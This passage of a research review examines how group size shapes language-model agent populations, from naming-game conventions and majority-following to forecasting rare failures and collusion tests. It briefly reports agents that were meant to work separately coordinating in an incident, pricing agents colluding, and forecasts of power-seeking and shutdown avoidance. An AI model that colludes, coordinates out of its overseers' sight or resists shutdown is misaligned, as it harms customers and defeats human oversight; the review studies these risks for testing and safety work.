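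These agents did not need a large population to develop a common vocabulary, and they could maintain one in a population of 1,000. These results don't show whether larger populations develop better grammar, because each message was a single symbol.

### Keeping experience equal

The vocabulary experiment is one of the few recent experiments to vary the number of agents while giving each one the same average amount of practice. Without that control, agents in the largest population might have done poorly only because they had practiced less.

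Even with this control, an agent in the largest population met each possible partner about 100 times, compared with about 11,100 times in the smallest. Learning the habits of individual partners is therefore harder in a large population, even if every agent has equal practice overall. This difference is part of living in a larger group, so researchers should measure it but need not remove it.

When all agents share one policy, giving each agent the same amount of practice creates the opposite problem. If 1,000 copies each act for as long as ten copies did, the shared network receives 100 times as much experience. The extra data alone might lead it to a new strategy, even if the agents never affect one another. Weng and Lee's larger grids produced more experience, but their network still learned from batches of 256 examples drawn from the latest 90,000. Those 90,000 examples covered the last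 100 time steps on the smallest grid and only 36 on the largest.

The shrub game offers a solution. Leibo and colleagues kept the total number of agents at 960 and varied how many lived on each island, so a population of 32 per island meant 30 islands. A researcher could use the same method to compare 960 worlds of one agent, 30 worlds of 32 and one world of 960. If every run were the same length, the shared network would receive the same amount of experience in each case. Keeping all the worlds the same size would test the effect of crowding, while enlarging each world in proportion to its population would test the effect of increasing both together.

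## Populations of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model receives a written prompt describing its situation, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. Agents in a population can all run on copies of one model and still behave differently, because each agent's prompt describes a different history.

In most experiments with populations of language-model agents, the model's weights stay the same between rounds, and the agents adapt only because their prompts record what has happened to them. Once an event drops out of that record, it no longer affects the agent.

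Extra agents in a language-model population cannot produce new responses, because the model's response to every possible prompt is fixed before the first round. They can only change which prompts come up, and therefore which existing responses the group ends up repeating. In contrast, more agents bring more mutations in an evolving population and more experience in reinforcement learning. Language-model agents that keep long notes or write freely to one another can build up more than a set of repeated responses, but the experiments that vary group size mostly use very short records.

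### The naming game

The naming game is a standard way to study how a group comes to share a convention. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word without knowing the other's choice. In the version for language models, both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each then learns what the other picked. An agent's prompt lists its last five games, with both words and the points scored, but does not mention any players besides the current partner. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

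*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of language-model agents playing this game settled on a shared word. The groups could favour one word even when the agents had no preference at the start.

Flint and colleagues then tested how this depends on group size and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. They used four older models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London.

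Querying a language model for every move of a million agents would take far too much computation. But each player picks one of two words, so a remembered game has only four possible outcomes, and an agent that remembers up to five games can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different records. For each record, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word and stored the results in a table. A simulated agent looks up its record and draws a word at random with those probabilities, which takes much less computation than querying the model.

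The surrogate seems to be accurate. In a preprint of the study, Flint and colleagues compared 64 of Phi-4's stored probabilities with 1,000 written answers for each. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In the three cases checked, groups of real model agents also chose each word about as often as simulated groups did.

### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

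An agent's individual preference is its choice when its record is empty. For each model and each of eleven word pairs, the researchers compared these preferences with the outcomes of 1,000 simulated groups of 24 agents. They chose pairs that earlier work had linked to social bias, such as "man" and "woman". They found three kinds of difference between individual preferences and group outcomes.

- **Amplification.** GPT-4o and Llama agents began with a preference for "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often than a single agent would.
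- **Creation.** The same models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents on both models initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but most of their groups settled on "gay".

The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Agents on all four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

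A simpler naming game, in which every agent has a fixed bias, can only amplify that bias. Language-model agents can also create or reverse a preference because their bias changes with their record of past games. For example, an agent might choose evenly between two words in its first game but lean towards one after a failed match. If every agent leans the same way, the group will drift towards that word even though no agent started with a preference.

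Flint and colleagues call these differences *collective misalignment*, but stress that the term refers to a gap between individual and group choices, not a conflict with human values.

### Why large groups become predictable

For every model and word pair, one word won more often as groups grew. It always won in groups of more than two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but only in groups of more than about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

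In a small group, a word that succeeds by chance in the first few games soon fills most of the agents' records, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a large group, these chance successes mostly cancel out. Records stay mixed for longer, so the outcome depends on how agents respond to mixed records.

A toy model shows how quickly chance matters less as the group grows. Each agent first picks one of two words by tossing a coin. The favoured word takes over if more than 40% of the group picked it and dies out if less than 40% did. At exactly 40%, another coin toss decides. The table compares the model's predictions with the results for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African".

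| Agents | Groups that chose "African" | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 40% figure is illustrative, though it happens to fit well except in the smallest group. The barrier is the same at every size, but a group of ten often starts on the wrong side of it by chance, while a group of 1,000 almost never does.

Size also affects how long agreement takes. Small groups settle almost at once. Some groups of intermediate size settle quickly by luck, while others stay divided for a long time. Their typical time to agreement grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. In the largest groups, nearly every run takes the same time.

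#### The mean-field model

To find out what an infinitely large group would do, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for the share of agents with each possible record. If x_k is the share with record k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave record k, because playing another game changes what they remember. The second counts agents that move to record k. Agents with record i meet agents with record j at a rate proportional to x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent has record k after they play. The equation includes neither the number of agents nor a random term.

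The group agrees when every record contains only the same word. The agreement is stable if a few agents with other records would soon adopt the group's word, and unstable if their own word would spread. The researchers determined which by calculating whether small deviations grow or shrink.

Flint and colleagues calculated in their preprint that agreement on either word was stable for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large group of these agents picks the favoured word only because it starts with empty records, which puts it on that word's side of the barrier. If nearly all the agents began with the other word in their records, the group would keep that word.

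With Llama, six of the pairs had only one stable agreement. Agreement on "gay" was stable but agreement on "straight" was not, which probably explains why the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. In a small group, all the agents can fill their records with "straight" before any agent's preference shifts. In a larger group, some agents still have mixed records, and "gay" can spread from them.

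Large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "less" or "more", because neither agreement was stable. Small groups could still agree on one of the two words by chance. Larger groups also failed more often to agree on "old" or "young".

#### More than many small groups

The independent-trials baseline cannot explain these results. If GPT-4o agents played in 333 separate groups of three, about 200 groups would settle on "African" and 133 on "White", but a single group of 1,000 would always settle on "African". Separate groups of five Llama agents would mostly choose "straight" no matter how many groups there were, while larger groups would mostly choose "gay".

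In these experiments, group size itself changed which outcome a group reached. It did not make a new strategy possible, because both words were available to every agent from the start.

*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) points out that changing the size of a group also changes how often each pair of agents interacts. This could explain part of the difference between small and large groups. In the naming game, an agent plays about two games per round whatever the group's size, so a given pair meets about once a round in a group of three but only once in 500 rounds in a group of 1,000. The PNAS study let any agent meet any other. Giving each agent in a large group only two regular partners would help separate the effect of group size from that of repeated contact.

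The main pattern held despite changes to the points, the length of the records and the randomness of the models' choices. It also appeared when agents could add short explanations to their words, but the researchers have not yet established whether groups still reverse preferences in that version.

### When larger groups fail to agree

Other experiments had almost the opposite result, with large groups unable to reach agreement. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave each agent a list of the other agents' current choices between two arbitrary options. One agent at a time read the list and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for matching.

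The researchers described the state of a group of N agents by

m = (agents choosing the first option − agents choosing the second) / N.

A 60–40 split gives an m of 0.2, and unanimous agreement gives 1 or −1. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero, they choose at random.

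Suppose a group is split 60–40. If β is 0.5, each agent chooses the majority option with a probability of 55%, so the expected split after everyone chooses again is 55–45. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and the majority grows. For a small majority m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the majority grows only if β is greater than 1. The same equation describes how the atoms in a magnet line up.

A majority force above 1 does not guarantee complete agreement. When β is 2, the majority in a very large group grows only to about 98%. Even in a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again will pick the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if

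β > (ln N)/2.

A group of 50 agents needs a majority force, β, above about 2 to agree, and a group of 1,000 needs one above about 3.5. A larger group can therefore fail to agree where a smaller one succeeds, even if its members are just as willing to follow one another.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that for most models, β fell as groups grew. At the critical group size, β drops below the level needed for agreement. The time to reach agreement grows logarithmically with group size below this point and exponentially above it. Larger groups can still agree in principle, so strictly speaking, size affects only how fast they agree, but the time needed soon exceeds any practical run.

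| Model | Approximate critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

In one simulation, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 agents and split every group that failed to agree. They kept splitting groups until the agents were in smaller groups that could agree, including one of 25.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their limits are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia), puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000 agents, but *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) lists the same four estimates. The figures for the largest groups also rest on few runs, and the preprint's measurement of how long 1,000 GPT-4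 Turbo agents took to agree came from only one run.

#### Why conformity weakened in larger groups

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the critical size to the difficulty of detecting a small majority in a long list. Agents always followed a 75–25 majority, whatever the group size, but followed small majorities less reliably as the number of agents grew. The paper gives a critical size of about 50 for Llama 3 70B instead of 30, partly because it defines the critical size as the one at which β falls to 1.

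De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation. They gave the models simple counting tasks and found that they were not much less accurate with longer lists, so they concluded that the weaker conformity had to do with the social situation in the prompt. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that can count opinions accurately when asked might not count them when asked only which opinion it supports.

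### Conformity in newer models

If detecting small majorities is the problem, more capable models should conform in larger groups. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their agents also saw everyone's current choice, but most of the 100 pairs of options were political or social positions on which a model might have a preference. The researchers therefore added a bias, h, to the formula:

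P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

An agent with a bias of 0.2 responds to an even split the way an unbiased agent would respond to a 60–40 majority for the biased agent's preferred option.

The researchers measured the majority force β and the bias h for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. The earlier decline in conformity is therefore not a general property of language-model agents. The researchers tested only three pairs of options, which is a small sample, and no groups larger than 500.

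Large groups may also fail to become unanimous even if the majority force stays the same as they grow. The force β needed for complete agreement rises from about 1.5 with 20 agents to 3.1 with 500. If β were 2.5 at every size, a group of 20 would agree completely, but a group of 500 would have a few dissenters.

Another recent experiment found no effect of size, but it tested a narrower range. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated discussions in which 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy but had instructions to try to fit in. Between 55% and 65% of them conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no consistent trend. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, another older model.

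#### Staying with an option that few members favour

Strong conformity can keep a group on an option it would not choose from an even split. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, the groups almost always stayed with it. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" moved to renewable energy from any starting point, because the agents' bias toward it was stronger than their conformity.

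A group can get stuck in this way if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and about 0.43 when β is 3, so stronger conformity can hold a group against a stronger bias. More than 60% of the option pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, as did about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the option they disfavoured, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed from those that returned.

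In this model, a larger group also stays stuck for longer. To escape, enough agents must happen to choose the other option at about the same time, which becomes exponentially less likely as the group grows. If β is 2 and the bias is 0.2, adding 100 agents makes the expected time to escape about 50 times as long. A disfavoured agreement could therefore have a persistence threshold, a group size above which it lasts for an entire run instead of appearing only briefly. The researchers have not measured how the duration of such agreements changes with group size.

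Researchers have tested how many agents with fixed opinions it takes to move a group from one agreement to another. In some cases, groups of 50 or more moved when the fixed agents numbered less than 10% of the ordinary ones. The formula depends on the ratio of fixed agents to ordinary ones, so if 10% is enough, five fixed agents can move a group of 50, but a group of 500 needs 50. The group can keep its new agreement after the fixed agents leave, even though none of its members remembers them.

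### How these results fit together

The effect of group size depends partly on how much of the group each agent can see.

| | Naming game | Majority study (2025) | Conformity study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent sees | Its last five games | Every agent's current choice | Every agent's current choice |
| Prompt in a larger group | No longer | Longer | Longer |
| Largest group | A million simulated agents | 1,000 | 500 |
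| Effect of a larger group | The favoured word wins more reliably | Conformity weakens in most models | Conformity holds or rises slightly, and bias weakens |

In the naming game, each agent has five games to consider whether the group has ten members or a million, so a larger group does not make its task harder. Adding agents mainly reduces the influence of luck. When each agent has to read everyone's choice, the list grows with the group, and the older models followed small majorities less reliably as it grew. The newer models handled lists of up to 500 agents without this problem.

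The 2025 and 2026 studies differ in the age of their models and in their options, which were arbitrary in one study and mostly meaningful in the other. Running both sets of models on the same options would show how much of the change came from better models. Giving naming-game agents a list of every agent's current word would test whether the amount of information explains the difference between the two kinds of experiment.

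What an agent sees of the group cannot explain every failure to agree. Large Llama groups failed to settle on "less" or "more" even though each agent saw only five games. A group may therefore lose the ability to agree because its members cannot detect the majority or because no agreement is stable.

These experiments also leave out much of what people mean by cooperation, since agents can choose the same word without dividing up work or finding out what others know. According to Öz, De Marzo described the results as showing a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

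### A case with more than a thousand agents

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately began to communicate and divide labour, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched took part.

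Identical ants also divide labour more clearly in larger groups, as shown by comparing colonies of different sizes. Without such a comparison, a single case cannot show that the number of agents was the cause. OpenAI names other causes, including tasks that appeared impossible and habits carried over from multi-agent training.

The number of agents could also have mattered only because more agents meant more chances for one to make the first contact, as in the independent-trials baseline. To test for any further effect, researchers would have to give the same tasks to groups of different sizes in a secure setting, with enough small groups to match the total number of agents in the large ones.

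## Predicting large-scale behaviour from small runs

Developers who want to know how a thousand agents will behave often have results only from much smaller groups. They can extrapolate in several ways, but each depends on assumptions that can fail when agents interact.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs a small world 300 times and never sees an unwanted strategy. If the strategy had a 1% chance of appearing in each run, it would still be absent from all 300 runs about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the chance per run is below about 1%. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance per run at about 3/n after n runs without the strategy.

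That upper limit is not very reassuring if the deployment is equivalent to 1,000 such runs. The table shows the probability that the strategy would appear at least once if its true chance equalled that limit.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the chance per run | Chance of appearing in a deployment worth 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
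| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To bring the risk down to 1%, the developer would need about 300 times as many test runs as the deployment itself contains.

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of producing the strategy and that no run affects another. Reusing one trained policy can break this assumption. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a policy that always adopts the strategy, and the other 99 produce policies that never do. A developer who trains one policy and tests it 300 times will very probably never see the strategy. These tests show that this policy is safe in the small world, but the next policy the developer trains still has a 1% chance of always adopting the strategy.

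The calculation also assumes that the deployment behaves like 1,000 separate copies of the small world. If it is instead one population 1,000 times as large, the figures in the table are only the independent-trials baseline, and they do not apply to a strategy that needs a larger world.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close each clean run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that have not happened yet. A language model might comply with a dangerous request only once in 10,000 replies. The researchers call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for each request in a test set, either by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful reply.

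They then look only at the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of a few distributions, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, if p is the elicitation probability, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest points and extend it.

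For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the request at the top 1% mark has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the request at the top 0.1% mark has 10^−3. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −4 to −3. If the trend is a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again.

| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | Source |
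|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

A deployment with a million requests would probably include one that gets a harmful reply about one time in 20, although the test might have produced none.

Jones and colleagues tried the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.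 Underestimates are more serious because they make a model look safer than it is.

The researchers also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions. The forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average in the most important cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

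The method has so far covered increases of up to a thousandfold, with deployment requests drawn from the same source as the test requests. It also relies on ten data points, so an unlucky test set can skew its predictions.

Interaction between agents is a bigger obstacle. The researchers calculate the chance of at least one failure among n requests as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is the fixed probability for one request. In a population, one agent's output becomes part of another's input, so the probabilities change during the run and tend to change together. In the naming game, some groups settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured, and no list of first-move probabilities would have revealed this.

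Researchers could adapt the method by treating a whole run as one request. They could save each run halfway, restart it many times from that point with different random numbers, and record how often the unwanted strategy takes over. They could then use the highest of these rates to forecast what would happen across many more worlds of the same size. To forecast for larger worlds, they would also have to assume how the rates change with size.

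### Simulating a large population with simple stand-ins

A surrogate is a simple model of one agent's responses that researchers can copy as often as they like. Flint and colleagues built theirs by recording a response for every possible history, which works only when the histories are short.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* describes a cheaper way to simulate agents that face more complicated situations. A researcher asks the language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fits a formula with two to twelve adjustable numbers to them, and runs as many copies of the formula as needed on a laptop. One test collected three thousand decisions for $0.44 in EconAgent, a simulated economy where each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend.

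Before fitting anything, the researcher should check that the pattern of interest depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent reported that its simulation reproduced Okun's law, which says that output tends to fall when unemployment rises. But the correlation was even stronger when agents decided whether to work by tossing a coin (−0.998 instead of −0.918), because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. The link between unemployment and inflation did depend on the agents' decisions. Its correlation was −0.62 in the original simulation and −0.67 with the closest surrogate, but −0.78 and −0.84 with surrogates of other models given the same prompt.

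#### When more agents make the surrogate more accurate

Suppose every agent sees the same population average, g, and updates its own state x as follows:

new x = ax + f(g) + noise,

where a is a constant and f describes how agents respond to the average. Averaging over all N agents gives

new g = ag + f(g) + average noise.

A surrogate that tracks only g predicts every term correctly except the last, which is the agents' average noise. If each agent's noise is independent with a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so the error with 10,000 agents is a tenth of the error with 100. This case is unusually favourable for prediction because the largest populations are the easiest to forecast.

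The advantage disappears when agents see different things. If a social network shows each community its own feed, members of a community are all misled in the same way. Five communities then produce only five independent errors, whether each has 20 members or 20,000, so the surrogate improves with the number of communities instead of the number of agents.

When agents respond only to their neighbours, a population average leaves out who is connected to whom. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, an invitation to a party reached 13 of them. Surrogate agents spread it to all 25 when they could talk to everyone, but to only 11.4 on average when each had about six acquaintances. The figure of six is a guess, since the town's real network was not available. With four acquaintances each, the invitation would have reached about 7 agents, and with ten, about 19.

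#### The size at which accuracy stalls

A surrogate's accuracy can stop improving even if agents make independent mistakes about the average. Suppose an agent that sees the true value works 80% of the time. Half the agents see a value that is too low and work 70% of the time, and the other half see a value that is too high and work 88% of the time. The average is 79%, but a surrogate that assumes everyone sees the true value predicts 80%. The mistakes do not fully cancel because the response levels off at high values.

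This one-point bias remains however many agents there are. The random error does shrink. Individual agents differ from the 79% average by nine points, so the random error is 9/√N points, which falls to one point when N is 81. Beyond that size, adding agents hardly improves the surrogate. In general, the size at which this happens is

N* = v/m²,

where v is the variance of the individual responses and m is the bias. A researcher can calculate N* from the fitted formula before running any simulation.

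For the EconAgent households, N* was about 29 for the decision to work, which levels off sharply, and about 25,000 for the decision to spend, which is close to a straight line. The surrogate's error for work was flat from 100 agents to 3,200. These figures are rough, since estimating N* from the simulations instead of the formula gave about 140 for the same model and up to about 100,000 for others.

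N* describes the surrogate rather than the agents, so no new behaviour appears in the population at 29 households. A surrogate whose error levels off at an acceptable value is still useful at any size.

Surrogates are least reliable for the rare, extreme events that safety researchers care about most. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, language-model traders produce the sudden large price swings seen in real markets. Surrogate traders that copied the models' habits, such as following trends, produced almost no extreme swings when trades were set to move prices moderately, but many when trades were set to move prices more strongly. Even a perfect description of each agent would therefore not have been enough to predict a crash without knowing how strongly trades move prices.

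#### A critical size that disappears

A surrogate can also help explain why a behaviour depends on group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proposed that older models stopped agreeing in large groups because they could not spot a small majority in a long list. To test this, the paper added the exact vote count to the prompt, and GPT-4o's tendency to follow the majority stopped weakening as the group grew. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, counted perfectly without help and showed no critical size.

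An extra sentence in the prompt or a better model can therefore remove a limit that appears to be a general property of groups. The estimated limits also vary widely between studies and model versions. The surrogate estimated a limit of about 1,600 agents for Llama 3.3 70B, while De Marzo and colleagues' experiments found a limit of at most about 50 for the older Llama 3 70B. If a developer relies on such a limit to keep agents from coordinating, that safeguard will probably fail when the model is next upgraded.

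### When the measure creates the jump

Some sudden changes with size result from how researchers measure success. Suppose a strategy works only if ten agents all do their part, and each does so independently with the same probability.

| Each agent does its part | The whole strategy succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a researcher records only whether the strategy succeeded, the results seem not to change while the agents improve from 50% to 70%, and then success rises quickly. Recording each agent's actions would have shown the improvement from the start. Cut-offs, such as the 10% rule for mining by the inland foragers, have a similar effect.

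Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether small runs can predict large-scale behaviour in single language models, where "scale" means the size of the network or the computing power used to train it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It argues that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from small models, because scores stay close to random guessing until models reach some critical scale.

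Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Tests that give credit only for a completely correct answer show sudden jumps, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the probability a model assigns to each correct word rises smoothly and predictably.

The argument continued after the reply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with smooth measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that smooth measures remove some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

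*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disagrees with both camps, and its explanation is the most relevant to populations of agents. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with or without a skill, and the share that acquire it rises smoothly with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a jump between two sizes if only one of those models happened to acquire the skill. The evidence comes from small models and partly retrained ones, because training many large models from scratch costs too much.

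Researchers can also miss a gradual change when they run only a few simulations at each world size. Repeating runs at each size reveals the change, and recording a continuous quantity, such as the average price in a market, can reveal it with fewer runs.

A smooth measure makes a harmful change easier to predict but does not reduce the harm. If ten agents can disable a safeguard only by acting together, the right-hand column of the table above is the relevant one.

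### Collusion as a test case

Researchers have already studied one unwanted strategy, collusion between sellers, at several group sizes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set prices in a repeated market. The agents could see past prices but not talk to each other. They counted as colluding if their prices settled above the competitive level, which is the level at which no seller could gain by changing its price alone. The researchers ran each group size ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

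| Sellers | Average rounds until collusion | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 36% |
| 4 | 542 | 11% |
| 5 | None within 1,000 | 3% |

Here, someone who tested only groups of two and three sellers would have wrongly concluded that the number of sellers hardly affects how soon collusion starts, and that adding sellers makes prices worse.

Five sellers might still be able to collude. None did in ten runs, but the true chance of collusion could be as high as 26%. The wait for collusion had also more than doubled between three sellers and four, so five sellers might have needed more than 1,000 rounds.

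Economic theory suggests where a hard limit might lie. In the simplest textbook market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller. N colluding sellers each earn 1/N of the total profit every round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the price war leaves everyone with nothing. If sellers value next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, collusion pays only if

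N ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Keppo and colleagues gave their patient sellers a δ of 0.95, which would allow up to 20 sellers to collude. Their market was more complicated, so the figure does not apply exactly. But because five is well below 20, difficulty coordinating is a plausible reason that five sellers failed to collude, and longer runs might overcome it.

### Telling a hard limit from a rate effect

Suppose a company plans to use 1,024 pricing agents, four in each of 256 towns, and each agent can see prices in nearby towns. The company wants to know whether collusion is more likely in this setup than in a single town. Running simulations at several sizes, all with the same density and the same total number of agent-steps (agents × rounds × runs), would make the comparison fair.

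| Sellers in each world | Towns | Runs of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2,560 |
| 16 | 4 | 640 |
| 64 | 16 | 160 |
| 256 | 64 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 10 |

Each row totals 10.24 million agent-steps. For each run, the researchers would record the average price in every town and whether any town colluded.

The single-town runs supply the independent-trials baseline. If 1% of them produced collusion, 256 separate towns would include at least one colluding town 92% of the time, so collusion in nine of the ten largest worlds would be expected even if connecting the towns had no effect. If none of the 2,560 single-town runs produced it, the chance per town would be below about 0.12%, and at most 26% of the largest worlds should contain a colluding town. The baseline probability of collusion in all ten would then be about one in 700,000, so the researchers could conclude that connecting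 the towns mattered.

They would still not know why. Running single towns for 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000 would show whether sellers there were only slow to start colluding. Starting a single town at the collusive price, with a matching price history in the agents' records, would show whether collusion lasts once it exists. If it soon collapses, the town is probably below the size needed for collusion to persist.

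Small runs can't prove that a strategy is impossible in a small world, even if it never appears in any of them, because the rule of three's upper bound on its probability never reaches zero. The proof has to come from the rules of the world. For example, sellers can collude by dividing up towns and staying out of each other's. This is impossible in a world with only one town, though such a world can still be used to test for price-fixing.

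#### Separating the causes

The ladder increases the number of sellers and the number of towns together. A second set of runs would vary them separately. The table gives the sellers per town in each combination.

| | 4 towns | 16 towns | 64 towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sellers | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 64 sellers | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 sellers | 64 | 16 | 4 |

The rows show the effect of more space for the same number of sellers, and the columns show the effect of more sellers in the same space. The diagonal from top left to bottom right keeps the density at four. The number of customers per seller should be the same in every cell. Otherwise, a shortage of customers could look like an effect of size.

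The researchers could then repeat the diagonal with longer runs and with several models instead of one. They should also switch communication on and off. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers could each send one message per round to all the others. Groups that mixed models were not always less prone to collude than single-model groups, so variety alone may not be a reliable safeguard.

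Results should include intervals as well as rates. Collusion in three of ten runs is consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, while 30 of 100 narrows the range to between 21% and 40%. A sound test of the method would be to record a forecast for 1,024 sellers, based on the four smaller sizes, before running the largest worlds.

The main difficulty is the amount of computing required. The ladder alone would require about 51 million decisions. Keppo and colleagues used more than 2,000 hours of computing on markets with no more than five sellers. Surrogates could make most of these decisions, with real language models used in the small worlds and in a few large ones to check that the surrogates still match them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a similar progression from simplified simulations to realistic but isolated tests, and investigating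 whenever one stage contradicts the last. It also warns that people may supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide problems in how the agents coordinate.

### Testing at full size or changing the conditions

Researchers disagree about how much attention the number of agents deserves. Some want developers to test whole systems under conditions close to real use. Hammond and colleagues call for tests of how agents behave together, and for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. They note that in some mathematical models of learning, behaviour usually becomes chaotic, and therefore unpredictable, as the number of agents grows. They suggest that regulators might even need to limit how many agents can interact in the most important systems.

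In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that developers must evaluate the system as a whole instead of its individual agents. They describe a wide gap between simplified tests and what happens in deployment. They explain that this gap is hard to close because the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, the agents keep adapting to one another, and tests must be repeated many times to account for chance.

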